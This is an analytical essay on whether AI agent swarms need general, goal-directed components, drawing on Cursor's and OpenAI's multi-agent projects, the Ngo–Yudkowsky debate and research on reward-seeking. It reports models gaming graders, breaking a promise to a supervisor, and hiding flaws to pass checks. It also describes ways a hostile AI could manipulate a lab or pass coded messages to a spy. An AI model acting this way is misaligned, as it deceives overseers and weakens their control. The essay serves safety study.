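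In July 2026, Cursor tested a redesigned system on a different project, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had to rebuild the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the internet or the tests that Cursor would use to grade them. The old and new systems ran on the same models with the same time limit. After four hours, the old runs had passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, excluding one run that Cursor had stopped early. The new runs had passed between 73% and 85%, and all of them later reached 100%.

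The run that Cursor stopped shows how badly uncoordinated work can go. In two hours, its agents made 68,000 changes to the code and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts with one another. At one point the project had three packages for SQL, a language for querying databases, apparently because planners kept solving the same problem without knowing about each other. The new system, using the same model, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

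Several of Cursor's changes gave agents more context or more discretion. A worker could flag a file that had grown too big, and another agent would split it up. An agent could also change a central part of the program outside its own task when that seemed necessary, provided it left a comment explaining why. Every agent started with a short guide in which earlier agents had recorded unexpected findings. These changes resemble the "panic button" and the shared view of the workflow that researchers had proposed for human crowd workers. The guide also partly answers Newman's worry that separate agents can't build on what they learn, though Lin calls it an early experiment.

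Cursor also changed other things, including how agents reviewed code and how the system stored it, so we can't tell from the test how much the extra initiative contributed. Still, Cursor chose to give its workers more discretion when it could have given them as little as it liked.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The compiler and the database were new versions of things people had already built, but in September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved something new about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

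According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. People gave the agents several famous open problems and some that they expected to be easier. About 100 agents solved one of the latter in roughly 50 hours, a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction.

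People then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the famous problems. They moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler result. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages.

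This account covers the division into groups but not how the agents within a group divided the proof. The messages suggest the agents were not isolated, so the group seems closer to Los Alamos, with its open discussions, than to a plant where each worker saw one dial. Each agent also ran on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that AI systems can do the inventing, but it gives little reason to think that bounded components could have done it.

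It also does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology is a harder kind of problem, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while the designers of a nanofactory would depend on experiments.

It is also unclear how much of the initiative came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who began the effort after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two famous problems. The rumour was about the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

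### What people still decided

In all these projects, people did relatively little of the work within subtasks. They chose the goal, wrote or repaired the specification, and changed the division of labour when the agents got stuck. These tasks are much of the integrator's job, where general ability should matter most if the objection is right.

Figures from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon suggest that the same is true of everyday work at an AI company. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. People remained most important in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

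Agents handled 11.9% of proposed changes from start to finish in September, and the 88% seems to be the rest. If so, it includes changes that a person redirected with one sentence as well as changes that a person mostly wrote, so it measures how often people contributed but not how much. The share that agents handled alone had also risen, from 7.5% in April. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited the company's recent gains to AI's help in building its successors. He added that Google would keep people in charge of the process.

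Ordinary businesses gave agents much less autonomy, at least until recently. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of the agents in commercial use took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Some of those interventions were probably due to caution or company policy, so they don't show that the agents could not have continued alone.

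The same article describes a project at the other extreme. Sixty-four copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, doing most of the work of translating the software tool Bun from one programming language to another. A translation like this has an unusually complete specification, because the old program already shows what the new one must do. Agents may need less help on such a project because it leaves fewer decisions to make.

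### Changing only the workers

Testing whether the workers' generality matters would require running the same project once with general workers and once with narrow ones, keeping everything else the same. Cursor's SQLite test comes closest, because it used different models in the same system.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
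| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |

All four combinations eventually passed every test. Lin concludes that a large task needs a frontier model for only a few steps, such as first dividing up the work and making the main design decisions. Once the planner has turned an ambiguous goal into detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

This result supports bounded components less than it seems to, because Composer 2.5 is cheap but not narrow. Cursor made it from Moonshot's general model Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals GPT-5.5 at software engineering. The workers compared therefore differed much more in price than in generality. The agents had probably also seen SQLite's public source code in training, so they may have needed less judgement than if they had worked from the manual alone.

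Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in a web-research task, and their result seems to point the other way. In teams with a coordinator, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one for all three companies' models, so a good plan doesn't always make up for poor workers. The results may differ because Kim's weak models really were weak, whereas Composer is excellent at programming. They may also differ because a web researcher has to judge what is relevant on every page, while Cursor's workers received detailed instructions and could test their code.

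There is also weak evidence that planning benefits from breadth. Lin found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. But GPT-5.2 was also the newer model, so the difference may have little to do with specialisation.

Work on small models shows that many subtasks don't need a large one. In the Hanoi experiment, small models without special training in reasoning made about as few errors per move as more advanced ones, so Meyerson and colleagues could choose a model mostly by price. They also note that companies increasingly give small language models focused subtasks to save money and make the results more reliable. But a small model can still be general. The pair of small models that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at drawing shapes from corrected descriptions is a better example of specialisation, but their workflow had only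 two steps. Protein designers use longer chains of narrow programs, and nobody seems to have run the same chain with general models in their place.

A better test could run Cursor's system three times with the same planner, manual, tests and time limit. The first run would use general workers with all the freedom they have now. The second would use the same workers but allow them to return only finished code, without notes, flags or changes outside their task. The third would keep those restrictions but use workers trained only to turn precise descriptions into code.

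If the second run did as well as the first, the workers would not have needed initiative, and if the third did as well as the second, they would not have needed general intelligence either. The researchers would also have to measure how much the planner did, because it might compensate for the narrow workers by writing longer instructions and settling more exceptions. Ideally the agents would build something that nobody had built before, from a deliberately incomplete specification.

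Companies have little commercial reason to run this test. In the cheapest SQLite run, the workers accounted for $411 of the $1,339 bill. Replacing them with narrow workers that cost nothing to run would have cut the bill by only 31%, not counting the cost of training them.

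## If the parts must be general, must they also be dangerous agents?

Cursor's workers were general models, and companies have little reason to replace such workers with narrow ones. If this never changes, and a project like nanotechnology does need components with general intelligence and initiative, the decomposition argument would fail as stated, because it relies on components that lack those traits. But the argument was meant to show that great engineering can be done without a dangerous agent, and that might still be true with general components.

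### The missing premise

The objection from general workers ends with a claim about evidence, that past projects don't establish what bounded components could have done. An objector who wants a conclusion about risk has to add two things. One is that components really do need what the workers had, which the historical record can't show by itself. The other is this premise:

*Nothing can supply what the workers contributed without also being goal-directed in a dangerous way.*

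A component can be goal-directed without being goal-directed "in a dangerous way". One that tries out bracket shapes until one carries 200 newtons is goal-directed, but its goal is to produce a drawing, and it stops once it has done so. Goal-directedness becomes dangerous when a system has a goal outside its task, keeps pursuing it after the task ends, and is too capable for people to stop. An engineer who hopes for a promotion meets the first two conditions but not the third.

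World knowledge is a minor problem for defenders of decomposition, because a translation system can have a great deal of it and still only translate. Initiative looks more worrying. Without being told to, an engineer might ask where the load will hang, or might secretly take over another team's test rig. Developers want only the first kind of initiative, so the premise amounts to saying that they can't, or at least won't, get it without the second.

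### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a version of this premise in 2021. Ngo thought developers might build AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less agentic. He attributed the combination of understanding and agency in humans to evolution. Our ancestors had to survive and compete with one another rather than solve equations. Genes also carry so little knowledge that each generation had to relearn what its parents knew, which favoured flexible learners. Developers train neural networks under different conditions. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little agency.

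Yudkowsky accepted much of this history but replied that Ngo was treating connected abilities as separate. Training a system to drive red cars, for example, would teach it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. A developer could perhaps teach the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but would struggle to make one that drove red cars well but couldn't drive blue ones. Yudkowsky thought that difficult engineering and outwitting people overlap in a similar way, because both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. Humans were one of his examples. Natural selection rewarded chipping stone axes and scheming against rivals, and the brains that did these things well could also build nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded.

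Ngo answered that ignorance of how two abilities work can also lead people to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind must both see and hear. This weakens the car comparison as evidence. Everyone knows that paint makes no difference to driving, but the dispute is over whether engineering and seizing power are as similar as driving two cars that differ only in paint, or as different as seeing and hearing. Yudkowsky had a theory of what engineering and seizing power have in common, but said he had never had much luck explaining it.

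The comparison also concerns only what a system can do, so it doesn't establish the premise, which is about what the system will try to do. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might only ever drive red cars, but he worried that it would still be able to drive a blue one if anything directed it to. A small change or a malicious user could redirect general components, which is a good reason to be careful with them, but that doesn't mean every such component is already a dangerous agent.

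Narrow systems have so far been less of a worry. Before AlphaFold 3 existed, Yudkowsky said people could maybe use it to design protein-built nanofactories safely if that took no kind of thinking beyond what protein folding takes. He didn't believe that condition held. AlphaFold 3 has since come out, but it can't design a factory, so his doubt still stands.

### What a shallow system could do

Yudkowsky imagined that the world could be saved by a computer-checkable proof of one very hard theorem, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. He conceded that there would then be a plausible, though not certain, way to get the proof safely. Developers could train a system to memorise huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns by practising against itself, then search through them very deeply. The system would never have to understand mathematics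 as abstractly as people do. Something would have to steer the search, but Yudkowsky thought this part might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

AI systems have since settled famous open problems, but at least in the case of Navier–Stokes, the result doesn't test this idea because the agents ran on a general model.

Yudkowsky thought science was harder to do safely than theorem-proving, because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a program can check a proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means looking for actions whose consequences will be informative. Yudkowsky placed a system that only analysed data from a particle collider, which it had neither built nor run, between the two, because it would lack some of what makes active science dangerous. But he couldn't think of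 a way to save the world with that ability alone.

A defender of decomposition can combine several abilities rather than rely on one to save the world. A nanotechnology project would include calculations, proofs and an enormous amount of data analysis, and different components could do each. If shallow systems can safely do those subtasks, Yudkowsky's concession covers a good part of the project. The danger would then be concentrated in the components that form hypotheses and plan experiments. People could guard a few such components more closely than thousands, but those few would also be doing the work that Los Alamos needed physicists to do.

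### Hard tasks and the pursuit of outcomes

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, defend something close to the premise without relying on a theory of what goes on inside a mind. They start from the work to be done, which they take to be on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people can only describe the result they want. The obstacles will be new and very different from one another, so no system can have a stored answer to each. It has to work out responses as it goes that still lead to the result. Barnett and Gillen conclude that any AI able to do this will behave, at least approximately, as if it is pursuing an outcome.

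They also define what it means for a goal to be about outcomes. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the system has achieved the goal. Then:

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one fact from another, and ε is a small number. The formula means that once you know how things turned out, you learn almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded from knowing what it did. "The bracket carries 200 newtons" is a goal of this kind. "Buy steel only from approved suppliers" is a constraint on conduct, because the finished bracket may look and perform the same wherever the steel came from.

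Barnett and Gillen accept that a capable AI can have constraints on how it pursues its goals. But they expect simple constraints to fail, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach an outcome will tend to find the loopholes. For example, an AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

Their argument about danger concerns how AIs are trained. Developers shape an AI by giving feedback on its behaviour, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. An AI that learns to run a factory might find that influence over the employees helps, and come to value influence partly for its own sake. Nobody would see this in its behaviour until it had a chance to gain much more influence.

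The claim about outcomes is convincing for a project as a whole. The Manhattan Project kept working toward a bomb despite setbacks, and when an extension to one uranium plant turned out to be pointless, its leaders expanded another plant. But someone who knew only the project's goal could not have predicted what a calutron operator would do when the needle on her meter moved, and her instructions were a much better guide. A project can therefore pursue an outcome persistently while many of its members don't pursue it at all.

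People who settle exceptions are more like the AI in the argument, but the outcome they want can still be small. The engineer with the leaking seal may try a dozen materials and argue with three suppliers to get a seal that holds in the cold. The work takes persistence and intelligence, and it ends when the seal works.

The argument also needs a threshold of difficulty above which work requires a dangerous agent. Barnett and Gillen say that AI can easily be both capable and safe at some useful work, such as fairly simple programming, and that difficulty is a matter of degree. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky what separates a machine that plays chess at a human level from one that could colonise galaxies at a human level. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was the ability to learn entirely new fields. Dividing a project makes each piece easier than the whole, so many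 of the pieces may fall below the threshold, wherever it is.

### Four hours at a time

Barnett and Gillen anticipated this kind of reply. They describe an AI research assistant that very quickly does four hours' worth of human work, reports back and waits for its next job. They want it to make research 30 times faster. If a researcher works 12 hours a day, the assistant has to produce 360 hours of work in that time, or 90 jobs. So the researcher has to assign a new job every eight minutes, which is too little time to understand four hours of new science.

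Barnett and Gillen also see a problem with memory. If the developers reset the assistant after each job, it will spend the next one catching up. They say a Manhattan Project scientist could not have caught up and done anything useful in four hours. If the developers let the assistant remember, it can build up skills and plan across many jobs, so the four-hour limit no longer restricts it much.

The eight-minute figure depends on the demand for a thirtyfold speedup. At three times the normal speed, the same researcher would assign nine jobs a day, one every 80 minutes, and could check at least the important ones. So the calculation shows that supervision limits speed, but not that short jobs are useless. That limit matters more if the work is urgent, as it would be on Yudkowsky's view that whoever builds general AI first must act promptly.

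An assistant could also remember some things between jobs without remembering everything. Ought's relay players had trouble picking up where strangers had left off, but Cursor's agents passed on what they learned in a short written guide that people could read and edit. An assistant that can plan across jobs only by leaving readable notes is easier to supervise than one with a private memory, though nobody could read all the notes at a rate of one job every eight minutes.

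Ngo had suggested in the debate that the limit might come from training instead of deliberate resets. If developers trained a system only on experiments that last a few hours or days, it might reason very well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because it had never needed long-term memory. Yudkowsky included limits on a system's attention among the obvious precautions, but did not think they would make the problem safe. He recalled a language model that was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. A system trained only on short tasks may therefore be able to work over periods ten times longer, without anyone intending it.

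### Planning without wanting

Integrators have to plan, and Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether planning is dangerous in itself. Ngo imagined a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan to get from one to the other. If the situation is imaginary, the system isn't trying to change anything. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone gave the same planner, unchanged, a description of the real world, it would write plans that worked on real people. A line of code could then send those plans to machines that carried them out. He thought the danger lies in the structure of planning, although people looked for it in whether a system cares about reality.

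Ngo asked whether training could at least produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the engineering and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system for designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Drexler doesn't think a planner needs any motive of its own. *The Platform* compares writing plans to generating images, and expects competition to favour models that produce alternatives quickly and cheaply. *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a single agent with an "agency", an organisation of AI systems in separate roles. The planners in an agency take their goals from a prompt and write plans for people to read, and the tasks have limits on time and money. Drexler adds that the components don't have to be specialised, so a very capable general model could fill any or all of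 the roles. This version of his model could survive the objection that human workers are general agents, because it only requires the components to have no lasting aims of their own.

Writers who draw on Drexler's work divide agency further, into four parts: goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. These often come from different sources. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which should be the patient's. A person can also make a plan without wanting to carry it out, as homeowners do when they work out how a burglar would get in. But these writers concede that training might not produce very strong planners without also giving them some unwanted goal, and that a developer might add one deliberately.

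These examples show that planning and wanting can be separated in minds with general intelligence, which counts against the premise if it means that separation is impossible. They are much weaker evidence if it means only that separation won't happen in practice, since the homeowner has plenty of aims and only sets them aside for a few minutes. Developers also have commercial reasons to put the parts back together. A coding agent that edits a file and tries again when a test fails is more useful than one that writes a plan and stops, so companies build loops that combine planning with a goal, knowledge and the means to act.

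An organisation made of harmless parts can still be harmful. One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* points out that corporations and ant colonies can be very hard to turn from their goals, even though they consist of many members. A company can go on polluting a river even when most of its staff would prefer it to stop. Prompted planners and limited budgets make an AI organisation easier to redirect, but someone would still have to check that a particular organisation changes course when people tell it to.

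### Loyal workers and Klaus Fuchs

The workers on the Manhattan Project all had aims of their own, such as earning wages, ending the war or advancing their careers, and together they still built the bomb. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues from how people organise large projects that institutions keep people on task through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without having to control what anyone thinks or hopes for. The historical record is much better evidence for this than for the original decomposition argument. It shows that general agents with private aims can do limited jobs without taking over, though it can't show that the projects would have succeeded without general agents.

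Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did good work on implosion, and in 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. Nobody could have caught him by inspecting his calculations, because they were sound and the harm came from something he did outside his job. He had so much to give away because Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion among the scientists. The inventive work needed people who understood the whole problem, and that understanding made a disloyal one dangerous. One of the women who cubed numbers on cards could have been just as disloyal and done far less damage.

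Still, Fuchs could only leak secrets, not stop the bomb or take control of the laboratory, partly because he was no more capable than the people around him. He would have had to outwit hundreds of very clever colleagues, or persuade thousands of people with other loyalties to join him. He was also subject to police, courts and counterintelligence services that the project did not run, and whose staff were about as capable as he was. They did catch him, but he confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

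AI components may not face the same limits. If they are much more capable than their supervisors, review becomes harder, because the supervisors may not understand what they are approving. Barnett and Gillen list ways a hostile AI could exploit a research laboratory. It could give careless researchers better results so that they gain influence, make security-minded managers look incompetent, or send coded messages to a human spy. Fuchs could have attempted some of this, but an AI could do it in thousands of places at once and at a computer's speed.

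Many components may also be copies of one model. Suppose each human worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. A project with 1,000 workers will have one disloyal worker on average. The chance that a given worker and the colleague who checks the work are both disloyal is one in a million. Now suppose that all the workers are copies of one model, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden aim, which every copy would share. The average number of disloyal workers is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of having none and a 0.1% chance of having 1,000. The chance that a worker and its checker are both disloyal rises to one in 1,000.

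A project can reduce this risk by using checkers from other developers, though models trained on much the same data may still share faults. It can also withhold context from most of its components and watch the rest closely. Experience with human projects supports such measures, but it can't show how well they would work against workers more capable than the people watching them.

### What training seems to produce

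Researchers have begun to study whether general models actually have aims beyond their tasks, which is partly an empirical question. Developers now train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For example, a model might learn to pursue the score itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one example, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after seeing what looked like a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

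The researchers could not just tell a model what its grader wanted, because models can be suspicious of such claims. They trained it on invented articles and textbooks instead. One copy of the model learned that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the first style, the measure is:

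grader gap = (rate of *f* when only the grader wants it) − (rate of *f* when only the other authority wants it)

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would score about zero, and one that sided with the user would score below zero.

Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The average gap stayed small when they set two other authorities against each other. The trend also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the job without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. The researchers also checked their measure on models with known habits.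 A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is evidence of an aim beyond the task, since the person who asked for an odd number did not get one. But the study doesn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. By the researchers' definition, a reward-seeker may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, and Fuchs's good physics would have looked the same either way. The study also followed a single run and did not compare broad with narrow training, so it doesn't show that generality caused the trend.

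*Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect a connection. It uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice in one environment. In 90% of them it uses a trick that works only in that environment, and in 10% it works out what the grader wants.

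| Number of environments | Practice with each local trick | Practice with reading the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 10 | 90 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 100 | 9 rounds | 100 rounds |

Varied training gives the model less practice with each local trick but just as much with the general strategy. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. One commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that this works only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

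The same reasoning would apply to any habit that helps everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully or working out what the user really wants. The Decoder's report on "beneficial trait" training describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a little training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and training without any health or science examples still helped on health questions. Varied training may therefore spread whichever general habits the graders reward, so the theory doesn't by itself predict a harmful aim.

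An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 gives some indication of how widely a learned aim affects a model's behavior. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

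An aim of this kind applies to any task with a grader, but according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high score only on the current episode. Such an AI is more like an engineer who cares about the salary than like Fuchs. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues, in an analysis it calls speculative, that such motives could still lead to people losing control. Neither the o3 experiment nor the toy model shows that an AI will pursue an aim after its task is over or gather power to do so, but neither rules this out for more capable models.

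Reward-seeking would be a problem for a decomposed project even if it never led to anything worse, because the project checks every component's output, so every subtask is graded. A component designing a bracket might know that the real load will hang from the tip, but that the checking program tests only for an evenly spread load. If the component wants only to pass the check, it has no reason to mention this, and the project loses the kind of warning that makes a general worker worth having.
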